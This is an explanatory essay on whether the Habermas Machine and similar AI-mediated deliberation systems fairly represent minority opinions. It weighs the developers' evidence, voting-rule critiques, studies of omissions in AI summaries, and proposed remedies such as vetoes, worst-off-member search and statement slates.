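# Does AI-mediated deliberation fairly represent minority views? The Habermas Machine and its critics

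## How the Habermas Machine turns opinions into a group statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI system from Google DeepMind that reads short written opinions from the members of a small group and drafts a text they might all endorse, called a group statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

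The Habermas Machine's developers offer it as a way to overcome the limits of citizens' assemblies, in which a small, randomly selected but representative group of citizens discusses a public question. France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies to help make national policy. Assemblies cost a great deal, take much of their members' time and work only at limited sizes, whereas a language model produces a draft in seconds. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, sketch how 1,000 residents might deliberate at once. The system would divide them among 100 virtual tables of ten, write one statement per table, merge the statements ten at a time, and then merge the results.

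Whoever drafts the common text decides which views it includes, and this matters more as the number of tables grows. If two people at each of those 100 tables hold a view and every table's statement omits it, the view of 200 people is lost before the second stage begins.

Those 200 people would form an opinion minority. Before deliberating, participants rate a position statement, a one-sentence claim such as "Taxes are too high", on a seven-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The opinion minority is whoever takes the less popular side, which means one or two people in a group of five. This is different from an ethnic, linguistic or other social minority, since a Welsh speaker may side with the majority on speed limits and a wealthy homeowner may be the only dissenter on house prices. The measure is coarse because people who think taxes are too low and people who think they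 are about right may both disagree that taxes are too high.

### The 2022 system

The main ideas came from an earlier DeepMind project, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The team recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and sorted them into 746 groups of four or five to consider policy questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A language model generated the questions from hand-written examples, and the team checked them by hand and removed any that risked provoking discriminatory attitudes towards groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or disability. That was a reasonable precaution with paid volunteers, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about the questions on which people with minority opinions are most likely to belong to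 social minorities.

Each participant had five minutes to write an opinion alone. The system then used two models, both built from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The first model generated 16 candidate statements from the question and all the opinions. The team had trained it further on earlier drafts that participants rated as well written. They chose not to filter those drafts by agreement, so that the candidates would keep a range of stances.

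The second was a reward model, which read one person's opinion and one candidate and produced a number for how much that person would agree. It had learned from participants' own ratings of earlier drafts. Running it for every person and every candidate filled in a table of predicted agreement. A social welfare function, a formula that combines individuals' scores into one score for the group, then picked the winner. Bakker and colleagues used the isoelastic family:

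$$
W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=
\begin{cases}
\left(\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1\\[2ex]
\left(\displaystyle\prod_{i=1}^{n}u_i\right)^{\frac{1}{n}} & \alpha=1
\end{cases}
$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s predicted agreement, and $\alpha$ sets how much the formula penalises inequality, and so how much a dissenter's low score counts. At $\alpha=0$ it gives the plain average, the utilitarian case, in which one member's high score can offset another's low one. At $\alpha=1$ it gives the geometric mean, the Nash case, which a single very low score pulls down sharply. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the lowest score counts. This is the Rawlsian case, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. The main experiments used the plain average.

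Participants preferred the resulting statements to those from models that were prompted but given no extra training more than 70% of the time. They also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group about 65% of the time. The second comparison was easier for the system to win because group members had written their own views without trying to reach a compromise.

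In 40.8% of rounds where the group began with at least one dissenter, the system produced a candidate statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The rate was 31.9% for the same model without the ranking step and 32% to 34% for the prompted models. The full method therefore improved on the simpler ones by seven to nine percentage points, but in about 59% of the divided rounds, no candidate had at least some agreement from everyone.

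To test whether the statements reflected the particular people in the group or were just agreeable prose, the team left one or two of the five opinions out of some drafts without telling participants. On the seven-point agreement scale, the people left out rated those drafts 0.47 points lower than the people whose opinions were included (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their ratings of writing quality barely differed. The drafts did respond to the opinions supplied, but half a point is a small difference. Many people will give a decent rating to a text that ignored their opinion, perhaps because someone else in the group had made a similar point, so approval ratings are a poor way to detect omissions.

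A further experiment compared the utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian rules directly. Choosing drafts to suit the least satisfied member should have raised that member's rating, but it made no reliable difference. In the only comparison clearly distinguishable from chance, the least satisfied member rated drafts chosen for the group's average higher than drafts chosen for that member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that their utilitarian version had already raised the lowest ratings, leaving little room for the other rules to improve them. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the choice of rule to matter, or the reward model's predictions may have been too rough. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

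Average ratings can hide cases where the group statement leaves out a minority's argument, as two of the published transcripts show. Asked whether to ban smoking in the home, three of four participants said no and one said yes, citing the burden on the health service. The system's statement described the home as a private space, opposed the ban and left out the health argument. Two participants strongly agreed with it, one somewhat agreed, and the dissenter somewhat disagreed. In the other transcript, one of five participants opposed subsidising house prices. The statement endorsed subsidies, repeated much of another participant's paragraph nearly word for word, and left out the objection. Both transcripts come from the system's own test data, but two cases are too few to establish how often this happens.

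Bakker and colleagues warned that someone might present a consensus text as "reflecting a unanimous view" when it misrepresents the minority, or use it to justify actions that would otherwise be unwarranted. They also worried that participants might mistake polished writing for agreement, which would give confident writers extra influence.

### The 2024 procedure

The Habermas Machine keeps the division of labour between a drafting model and a predicting model. It changes the selection rule and adds a round of criticism. For each question, the procedure of Tessler and colleagues runs as follows:

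1. Each participant, usually one of five, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The drafting model, again a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16.
4. A ranked voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and returns one winner. The system repeats the drafting and simulated voting to obtain several winners, normally four.
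5. The participants rank these finalists themselves, and the Schulze method picks the initial group statement from their real rankings.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the initial winner. Simulated and real votes follow as before.
8. The participants choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

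The whole round takes about 15 minutes. It is a form of caucus mediation, in which participants communicate only with the mediator. Shy dissenters therefore don't have to confront a hostile majority, but other participants see only as much of a dissenter's good argument as the drafts include.

Participants see only four of the 64 drafts that the system generates in four runs of 16. A reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters eliminates the other 60, and if it mispredicts someone's preferences, it can discard a draft that person would have liked before anyone ranks it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that language models in such systems both write the collective statements and infer the preferences used to select among them. Participants can object once, in the critique stage, but only to the winning statement.

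The Schulze method compares every pair of statements by counting how many people rank each one above the other. A statement that beats all its rivals wins outright. Sometimes there is no such statement, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then traces chains of victories from each statement to every other and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. The statement with the stronger chains wins. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the developers chose this rule because it resists strategic voting and has "independence of clones". The second property matters here because language models tend to produce near-copies. Under many voting rules, nine versions of one compromise would split their supporters and let a less popular statement win.

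The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of the scores in the 2022 formula. That formula relies on the simplifying assumption that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call this assumption questionable and add that the formula may reward exaggeration, since a participant who overstates a dislike can lower the group's score. A ranking removes both problems by recording only the order of preference, but it also discards the difference between a mild preference and a strong objection, which is often what a minority most needs to convey.

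### What an equal vote leaves open

Tessler and colleagues describe the selection as fair because each participant's vote has equal weight in the simulated election. An invented example shows how much that leaves undecided. Suppose five people would rate two candidate statements like this, with 7 for strong agreement, 4 for neutral and 1 for strong disagreement:

| | Statement A | Statement B | Favoured |
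|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by persons 1 to 5 | 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | |
| Ranked vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | A |
| Utilitarian mean | 4.6 | 4.4 | A |
| Nash score | 3.21 | 4.37 | B |
| Rawlsian minimum | 1 | 4 | B |

Every ballot counts equally, but the ranked vote still selects A, a statement that two of the five people strongly reject. Their ballots show that they prefer B but not by how much, so being neutral on B and strongly opposed to A looks the same as slightly preferring B. Under the isoelastic formula, A wins at $\alpha=0$, but even a very mild aversion to inequality ($\alpha$ above about 0.17) makes B win.

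The example shows that equal votes do not guarantee equal satisfaction, and that someone must decide how far concern for equal satisfaction should limit equal voting. It does not prove that B is the right answer. Three people feel neutral about B and nobody is enthusiastic, so choosing it would replace a text the majority love with one that no one minds. A strict Rawlsian rule would also let a single person block any draft by claiming to detest it.

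Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think the developers decided wrongly because the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian" and will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. The 2024 study did find that minorities influenced the text, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this was true on average and isn't guaranteed for any particular group. They also use clone independence to argue against the system. The model could draft 99 neutral statements, which voters see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a bare majority prefers the insult, it wins, and the 99 alternatives count for no more than one.

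Their remedy is a standard called the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin devised in the early 1980s. It gives every coalition blocking power in proportion to its size. A coalition with 40% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it.

In the five-person example, whether the dissenters can block a draft under this standard depends on the pool of drafts. If the pool contains only A and B, the two dissenters prefer just half of the alternatives to A and cannot block it. If the model instead writes 16 drafts, ten that everyone rates like B and six that everyone rates like A, the dissenters prefer 62.5% of the pool to any A-type draft and can block all six. The Schulze method would return an A-type draft in either case, because each one beats each B-type draft by three votes to two. Under that method, the dissenters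 would avoid A only if the model drafted nothing like it. A drafting model that leaned towards the majority would therefore reduce both the minority's options and its power to block.

The developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, concede that the 2024 system had no mechanism for making its candidate statements diverse or representative, beyond preventing exact duplicates. Generating more candidates may not help. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a re-implementation of the system with a smaller open model and between one and 50 candidates. A measure of how badly the statement fits the worst-off participant (lower is better) was 15.54 with one candidate, 19.61 with 20 and 15.55 with 50. This is indirect evidence, because the measure comes from a language model's probabilities rather than people's ratings. Still, one would expect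 this result if a majoritarian vote makes the final choice, since a larger pool also contains more drafts that suit the majority.

*Habermolt* (2026) presents a system in which each participant has an AI agent, so no single model does all the drafting. Each agent can read all the opinions and submit its own candidate statement when it judges that an important position is missing. The agents then rank the candidates, and the Schulze method picks the winner as before. People with a minority opinion can thus get their preferred wording onto the ballot, but it still needs votes from the other side to win.

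## The developers' case: minorities get their share of the text

A majoritarian voting rule can still produce texts that represent minorities fairly, because the drafts may already be compromises and dissenters can criticise the winning draft. The developers' main argument is that this happened when people used the system. Tessler and colleagues tested it between January and August 2023 with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, most of whom came from an online crowdsourcing platform. Most groups discussed three questions in about an hour. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. The team registered its sample sizes and primary analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

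### Comparison with human mediators

To find out how hard the task is for people, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for statements the group liked best. In each round, the other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the Habermas Machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

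This is a modest lead over amateurs. The explainer *habermas machine* notes that the mediators came from the same pool as the other participants. They also had no critique round, so the comparison covers first drafts only. A professional who could ask follow-up questions might well do better. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected the ratings, but people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the team adjusted for it. The developers put less weight on beating humans than on speed, fairness and scale.

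The evidence more relevant to minorities comes from 155 outside raters who read both kinds of statement. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's perspective and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. Yet in the one-page summary at the front of the paper, Tessler and colleagues list "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which external judges rated the machine higher.

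The closest result in the main text is narrower because it concerns the writer's own opinion. A mediator can keep their own views out of a text and still leave out a dissenter's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues used a better word in 2026, writing that people perceived the machine's statements as "more impartial". The null results don't prove that the machine and the humans treated minorities equally well, since 155 raters could have missed a small difference. But the only advantage the raters found in covering people's views was in covering the majority's.

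### Critiques and convergence

Dissenters get their best chance to change the text in the critique stage. In three cohorts with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it. To test this, the team had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, one given the critiques and one not. Participants ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, so the critiques improved the text in the group's judgment.

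The opinion minority averaged 29% of a divided group. Even if every minority member preferred the revised text, about half of the majority must have preferred it too. This supports the developers' case, because it means the majority was not just putting up with concessions. But the majority was also large enough, at 71%, to produce the whole result without any support from the minority, so the overall preference for revised statements does not show whether the minority liked them.

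Using the same cohorts, the team removed parts of the system and measured how people's ratings changed. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the simulated election, which Chooi and colleagues criticise as majoritarian, contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. A different voting rule might do as well, but its proponents would have to show that.

Deliberation also left the groups less divided. The team measured group agreement as the percentage-point gap between the members on each side of the position statement, so a group split four to one scores 60. Average agreement rose by about eight points (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 in the three cohorts). In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a group of five with no neutral members, one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so an eight-point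 rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

Participants' own reports are consistent with this small shift. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Still, when they had to choose the text that best expressed their current view, they picked the final group statement over their own original opinion two-thirds of the time.

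The team tested whether people converge just from learning what others think by having 372 people in 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions, with no group statement. Group agreement did not change. Some part of mediation therefore seems to produce the convergence, but it may not be the AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's. They suggest that caucus mediation itself may cause the effect. The comparison somewhat favors the human mediators because it includes only the rounds in which their statements were more popular.

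Less division benefits a minority only under some conditions, because group agreement reaches 100 whether a lone dissenter persuades the other four or gives in to them.

### How the minority weight works

The developers' most direct evidence on fairness is the minority weight, an estimate of how far the opinion minority determines the position that a group statement takes. They calculate it in five steps:

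1. A language model called Sentence-T5 converts each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The researchers also embed two stock sentences for each question, one that plainly agrees (with raising taxes, say) and one that plainly disagrees. The line from "disagree" to "agree" is the position axis.
3. They project every opinion and every group statement onto this axis, which gives each text one score for how far it leans towards agreement.
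4. A regression finds the mixture of the members' scores that best predicts the group statement's score.
5. The weights on the minority's opinions, added together, are the minority weight. The researchers repeat the estimate for each kind of split, such as four against one, and average the results.

In symbols, let $e(x)$ be the embedding of a text $x$. If the scale runs from 0 at the "disagree" sentence to 1 at the "agree" sentence, the position score is

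$$
s(x)=\frac{\bigl(e(x)-e_{\text{disagree}}\bigr)\cdot\bigl(e_{\text{agree}}-e_{\text{disagree}}\bigr)}{\lVert e_{\text{agree}}-e_{\text{disagree}}\rVert^{2}}
$$

and the regression looks for weights $w_i$ such that

$$
s(\text{group statement})\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,s(x_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1 .
$$

The minority weight is the sum of $w_i$ over the members of the opinion minority. If every opinion counted equally, it would match the minority's share of the group.

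Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. In the revised statements, their weight rose to 0.36. The standard error of 0.03 implies a range of roughly 0.30 to 0.42, from barely more than the minority's share to almost one and a half times that share. Tessler and colleagues infer that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. Since participants also preferred the revisions, they argue that the system finds common ground rather than merely swinging from one side to the other.

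This is a strong answer to the suspicion that the machine simply writes down what most people think. The size of the concession is easy to overestimate, though. Suppose the majority's opinions all score 0.8 and the minority's all score 0.2. A weight of 0.29 puts the initial statement at

$$
0.71\times 0.8+0.29\times 0.2=0.626,
$$

and a weight of 0.36 puts the revised one at

$$
0.64\times 0.8+0.36\times 0.2=0.584 .
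$$

The text has moved 0.042 toward the minority, or 7% of the distance between the two sides, and remains on the majority's side of the midpoint. The revised statements that Tessler and colleagues say "overweight" the minority are slightly softer versions of the majority's position.

The developers would not see this as a failing. In the Naked Scientists interview *AI can help us find common ground* (2024), co-author Christopher Summerfield says that a statement should obviously reflect the majority view because in a democracy the majority should guide the solution. Influence in proportion to numbers is a reasonable standard, and most people apply it to seats in a parliament, but it is less obviously right for a text that is supposed to represent everyone. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* describes a search method that builds a statement piece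 by piece to suit whichever participant likes it least. By a language model's estimate, the method's statements fitted the worst-off participant better than those of a re-implemented Habermas Machine. If that estimate is right, a text that reflects views in proportion to their numbers may not be the best one available for the dissenter.

### What the position score misses

The minority weight measures position, but people in a minority usually care about their reasons as well. An invented statement such as "We should raise taxes, although one of us fears that small shops will close" tells the reader that someone objected and why, yet it might well score closer to plain agreement than "We should raise taxes a little". The score uses a single direction among the embedding's 768 dimensions, and the researchers treat the rest, where most of the reasons would be, as a residual. In the 2022 smoking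 example, the dissenter's point about the health service disappeared from the statement, and a position score is poorly suited to detect the loss of a reason.

The error can also go in the other direction. *habermas machine* reproduces a session on compulsory voting from the study's supplementary materials. The winning statement acknowledged the possible benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which no participant had suggested. Four of the five participants ended up against fining non-voters, and one still dissented. Someone who favours compulsion because turnout is too low gets something from the investment proposal, but the proposal has no obvious place on an axis from "voting should not be compulsory" to "voting should be compulsory". Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the measure "imperfect"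 because common ground often involves new ideas and framings that are more than a mixture of the original opinions.

Even as a measure of position, the score is rough. Its correlation with participants' own ratings of the position statements is 0.64, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. This shows that the axis is related to people's stances, but the correlation is too weak to place a particular paragraph on it with confidence. The researchers also acknowledge that they could have chosen other embedding models or drawn the axis differently.

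Another problem is that a vague statement may well land near the middle of the axis, which would count as minority influence in the regression. If revised statements are vaguer than initial ones, some of the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 could reflect that vagueness rather than a concession to the minority.

That would matter because vagueness does not seem to win dissenters over. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) analysed Habermas Machine statements on eight topics, using only groups that began with people on both sides. They used a language model to simulate readers with different backgrounds, asked whether each statement permitted or prohibited particular cases, and counted a statement as ambiguous when the answers diverged. More ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones,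 while the amount of disagreement hardly changed. The finding is only a correlation, and the simulated readers may not reflect real ones well. On a separate set of 20 university speech policies, their ambiguity scores had a correlation of 0.48 with scores from real people.

The weight is also an average, so it would still be 0.29 if half the groups gave their minorities no weight and the other half gave them 0.58. The finding therefore does not reassure Chooi and colleagues, because extra weight for dissenters in one group does not help a dissenter whose view was left out in another. The spread of weights across groups would be more informative here than the mean, but a regression that pools many groups to get one stable estimate is not designed to show it.

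Pooling could also hide unequal treatment of social minorities. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the personalised reward model may misread people from underrepresented groups or people who struggle to express their views. Language models may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. People over 65 were underrepresented in the training sample. Because the researchers define the minority only by its side of the question, its weight could be proportional overall but low for dissenters from these groups. In a talk reported in the GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler and Bakker acknowledged that such a system might favour majority opinions and subtly marginalise minority ones.

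### Whether dissenters endorsed the text

A minority can get its exact share of a group statement's position and still reject the statement. In the worked example above, the people at 0.2 receive a text at 0.584, and the calculation does not measure whether they find it acceptable. The most useful figure would be how strongly members of the opinion minority agreed with the winning statements, but the main text of the 2024 paper does not report it. It gives ratings for participants as a whole, and a high overall rating is easy to reach when 71% of a typical divided group is on the majority side.

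Summerfield told The Naked Scientists that the statements give people in the minority "we think, the sense" that their voices have been heard. The public data could test this belief, since they record each participant's initial position and agreement with each statement. If the rise in minority weight from the initial to the revised statements matters to minority members, their ratings should increase by more than the majority's. The ambiguity analysis by Dong and colleagues uses the same ratings but combines both sides, so it does not test this.

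Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who did not get the outcome they wanted to accept it as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that work on AI and collective decisions has focused far less on losers' consent than on scale. Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's lead developers, is a co-author. To study losers' consent, they ran an experiment with 181 people. Participants voted on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, and all of them then encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some first explored an interactive chart of other people's predicted support, with recordings of those people describing relevant experiences from their own lives. They rated the decisions as more legitimate than participants without the chart did, and reported more trust and a better understanding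 of other views. They were not consistently more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them.

This was a different system and a different task, so the result cannot be carried over to the Habermas Machine. It is still relevant to the 2024 control group, in which people saw each other's opinions and group agreement stayed flat. Tessler and colleagues treat that as the weaker condition because nobody moved closer together. But a dissenter may accept a decision more readily after hearing the other side's reasons, even without changing position, and a measure of group agreement would not show that effect.

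## The case that minority views are dropped or worn down

Critics of AI mediation allege both erasure, in which the text leaves out a view that people still hold, and homogenisation, in which people give the view up. Either can happen without the other. A group statement might leave out a dissenter's view without changing her mind, or it might report her argument in full just before she adopts the majority's position. Researchers can look for erasure by comparing a text with the opinions it was based on, but to find homogenisation they have to ask people what they think afterwards.

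### Erasure in AI summaries

The main evidence for erasure comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduces a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and judged a summary, including how well it represented their perspective. The researchers used these judgements to train a small judge model to predict the score that an opinion's writer would give a summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

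To study minorities, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed the participant's life. They defined minorities in two ways. The subjective minority was everyone who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. The statistical minority was the 10% of opinions whose embeddings were least like those around them. On tariffs, the researchers applied the statistical test separately within each stance, so this minority was people with unusual reasons for their stance, not people on the less popular side.

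| Group compared with everyone else | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their opinion was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Statistically unusual opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random subsets | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The gaps are larger than they look because the judge's scale runs from 0 to 1, but ordinary ratings of 1 to 5 span only 0.25 to 0.75. A gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale, and a gap of 0.03 to 0.04 is about a quarter to a third of a point. When the researchers extended the statistical test to all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036. It ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so choosing a stronger model did not remove it.

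The two definitions cover almost entirely different people, with less than 10% overlap. One person who felt alone had written that more data was needed on tariffs, a view many others shared. Another credited tariffs with restarting conversations about race and did not know this was unusual. Neither group is the opinion minority that Tessler and colleagues studied. This makes the statistical result more informative in one respect, because it covers the unusual reasons that the minority weight misses.

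The weak point is the judge model. Its scores correlate with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model the team tried. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions, but a systematic error would not. For example, the judge might give unusual opinions low scores, even when the summary covered them well, because its training data contained few like them. The random subsets cannot rule this out, but ratings from the people who held those opinions could.

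Some omissions are also reasonable. One of the statistically unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 people's experiences doesn't need to include it. Leaving out an objection to a policy because only one person thought of it is harder to justify, since that person may be right.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found other gaps in how AI summaries represent speakers. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. A separate model tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the team compared the reconstruction with the original speech. People who spoke midway through a debate were represented least accurately. This effect was weakest in GPT-5, while two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4,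 left out many of these speakers entirely. Speakers of languages with less text online were also represented less accurately, even when the models worked from official English translations. Most models included more of what left-of-centre parties had said.

These are not biases against minority opinions as such, since the largest group in that parliament was on the centre-right and anyone can end up speaking in the middle. But haphazard omissions still hurt minorities more. If a summary misses each speech independently with a probability of 30%, a view held by only one speaker disappears 30% of the time, while a view shared by five speakers disappears 0.24% of the time.

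Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the order effect. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries did reduce it, but left the language and party gaps in place. This gives some support to the developers' plan for virtual tables, which also works in stages. In that plan, however, ten people already compete for space in the first text, whereas Cunningham and colleagues first summarised each speech separately.

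### How far this applies to the Habermas Machine

Both studies tested models prompted to write a summary. The Habermas Machine also lets participants vote and write critiques, which dissenters can use to restore what the first draft omitted. Its developers also trained it for the task. When Tessler and colleagues compared it with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model, they found evidence that the Habermas Machine performed better. Tessler, Evans and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's training on human preferences.

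This is a fair reply to anyone who applies the DeliberationBank figures directly to the Habermas Machine. But the Habermas Machine may still have the problem, because a system can perform better overall without covering minority views better. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old. DeepMind's released code runs on prompted models, so a city council that used it would get the votes and critiques without the special training.

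Most of the votes are predictions, which creates another risk. Suppose that in a group of five, two people prefer a draft that suits the majority and three prefer a compromise. The compromise should win, but if the reward model wrongly predicts one of those three votes, the majority's draft wins three to two and the group does not see the compromise. Repeating the simulated election may not help, since the model bases its prediction on the same opinion each time and could make the same mistake.

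Such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English. Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare them to a confusing ballot, which makes an election unjust even if the count is perfect. They propose showing participants their predicted preferences so that they can correct them, and having the system ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. They also suggest counting votes by a method that outliers and errors do not easily sway. That method could disadvantage minorities, because it may not distinguish a sincere lone dissenter's vote from a prediction error.

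They also concede that a version for large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Such statements can leave out minority views without favouring the majority, because they include nobody's reasons.

### Writing for the worst-off member

Carter Blair and Kate Larson try to build fairness into the writing itself. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, they treat a statement as a sequence of choices, one for each token (a word or part of a word). For every participant they prompt a language model with that person's opinion, so that its probabilities stand in for what the person would want to say next. The better-performing of their two search methods, beam search, works like this:

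1. A base model proposes likely next tokens for each unfinished statement.
2. Each participant's model scores every extended statement by how probable it finds the text so far.
3. The search takes the lowest of these scores as the statement's value.
4. It keeps the four statements with the highest values and repeats the process until the text is complete.

Their other method, lookahead search, tries out short continuations before committing to each token. To evaluate a finished statement $X$ of $L$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$, Blair and Larson calculate its perplexity for each participant $i$ and take the worst result:

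$$
\mathrm{PPL}_i(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_i(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\right),\qquad
\mathrm{EPPL}(X)=\max_i \mathrm{PPL}_i(X)
$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability assigned by participant $i$'s model, and lower perplexity means a better fit. A perplexity of 2.87 means the model gave each token a probability of about 35% on average (the geometric mean), and a perplexity of 15.69 means about 6%.

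The table shows results for three questions from the Habermas Machine dataset. The last column comes from another experiment, which used a different writing model and five questions. In that experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked statements from six methods from each participant's point of view. The column gives each method's worst rank across participants, averaged over repeated runs.

| Method | Perplexity for worst-off member | Worst rank out of 6 |
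|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead search | 4.18 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 or 5 drafts for the worst-off member | 6.35 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts for the worst-off member | not tested | 3.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 9.67 | 5.40 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 | not tested |

The new methods score much better on perplexity, but the test is biased towards them because the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote their statements, guided the search and calculated the scores. The original statements came from Chinchilla, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that this difference may explain why those statements scored poorly. Predictable wording also scores better on perplexity, which is a drawback because people in the field already worry about bland texts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, beam search barely beat the Habermas Machine and lookahead search did worse.

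The strongest method in that column is simply to write 50 drafts and keep the one that best fits the least satisfied member. It changes only how the system selects a draft. Bakker and colleagues tried something similar in 2022 with 16 drafts, and it did not reliably change the ratings of the people it should have helped. The results may differ because the pool of drafts was larger, or because language models are poor stand-ins for dissatisfied people. Blair and Larson did not ask people to rate any of the statements. When they checked their method against ratings that 42 people had given to statements on abortion, they called the correlation "somewhat low".

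### Vetoes and multiple statements

Another way to protect minorities is to let them strike out drafts. Chooi and colleagues describe a procedure that satisfies their proportional veto standard. The system picks a person at random, removes the remaining draft that person likes least, and repeats until one is left. In the earlier pool of 16 drafts, six resembled statement A, which two of the five people detested, and ten resembled the milder statement B. If the 15 strikes fall equally, each person gets three. The two dissenters remove all six A-type drafts, the other three remove nine of the B-type drafts, and one B-type draft survives.

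The researchers tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes picked statements that fell well short of the standard. Language models that just wrote a consensus statement did well, as long as the researchers had properly tuned them to the population. This qualifies the case that minority views are erased, since a good drafting model may find common ground that the voting rule does nothing to protect.

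Both remedies still produce a single text, which may not represent everyone. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for methods that represent diverse perspectives without "collapsing them into false consensus". One candidate is a slate, a short list of statements that each express a different outlook. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a way to write one in *Generative Social Choice*. A language model drafts statements that suit particular subsets of people and predicts how well each statement captures each person's view. An algorithm then adds statements to the slate one at a time.

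The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, a group must have at least $n/k$ members. If some possible statement would satisfy all of them to a given degree, the process must assign at least one of them a statement that satisfies that person to the same degree. For 100 people and five statements, the threshold is 20, so a view shared by 12 people is not covered. Two dissenters in a group of five are covered only if the slate has at least three statements. The proof also assumes that the language model drafts and predicts perfectly.

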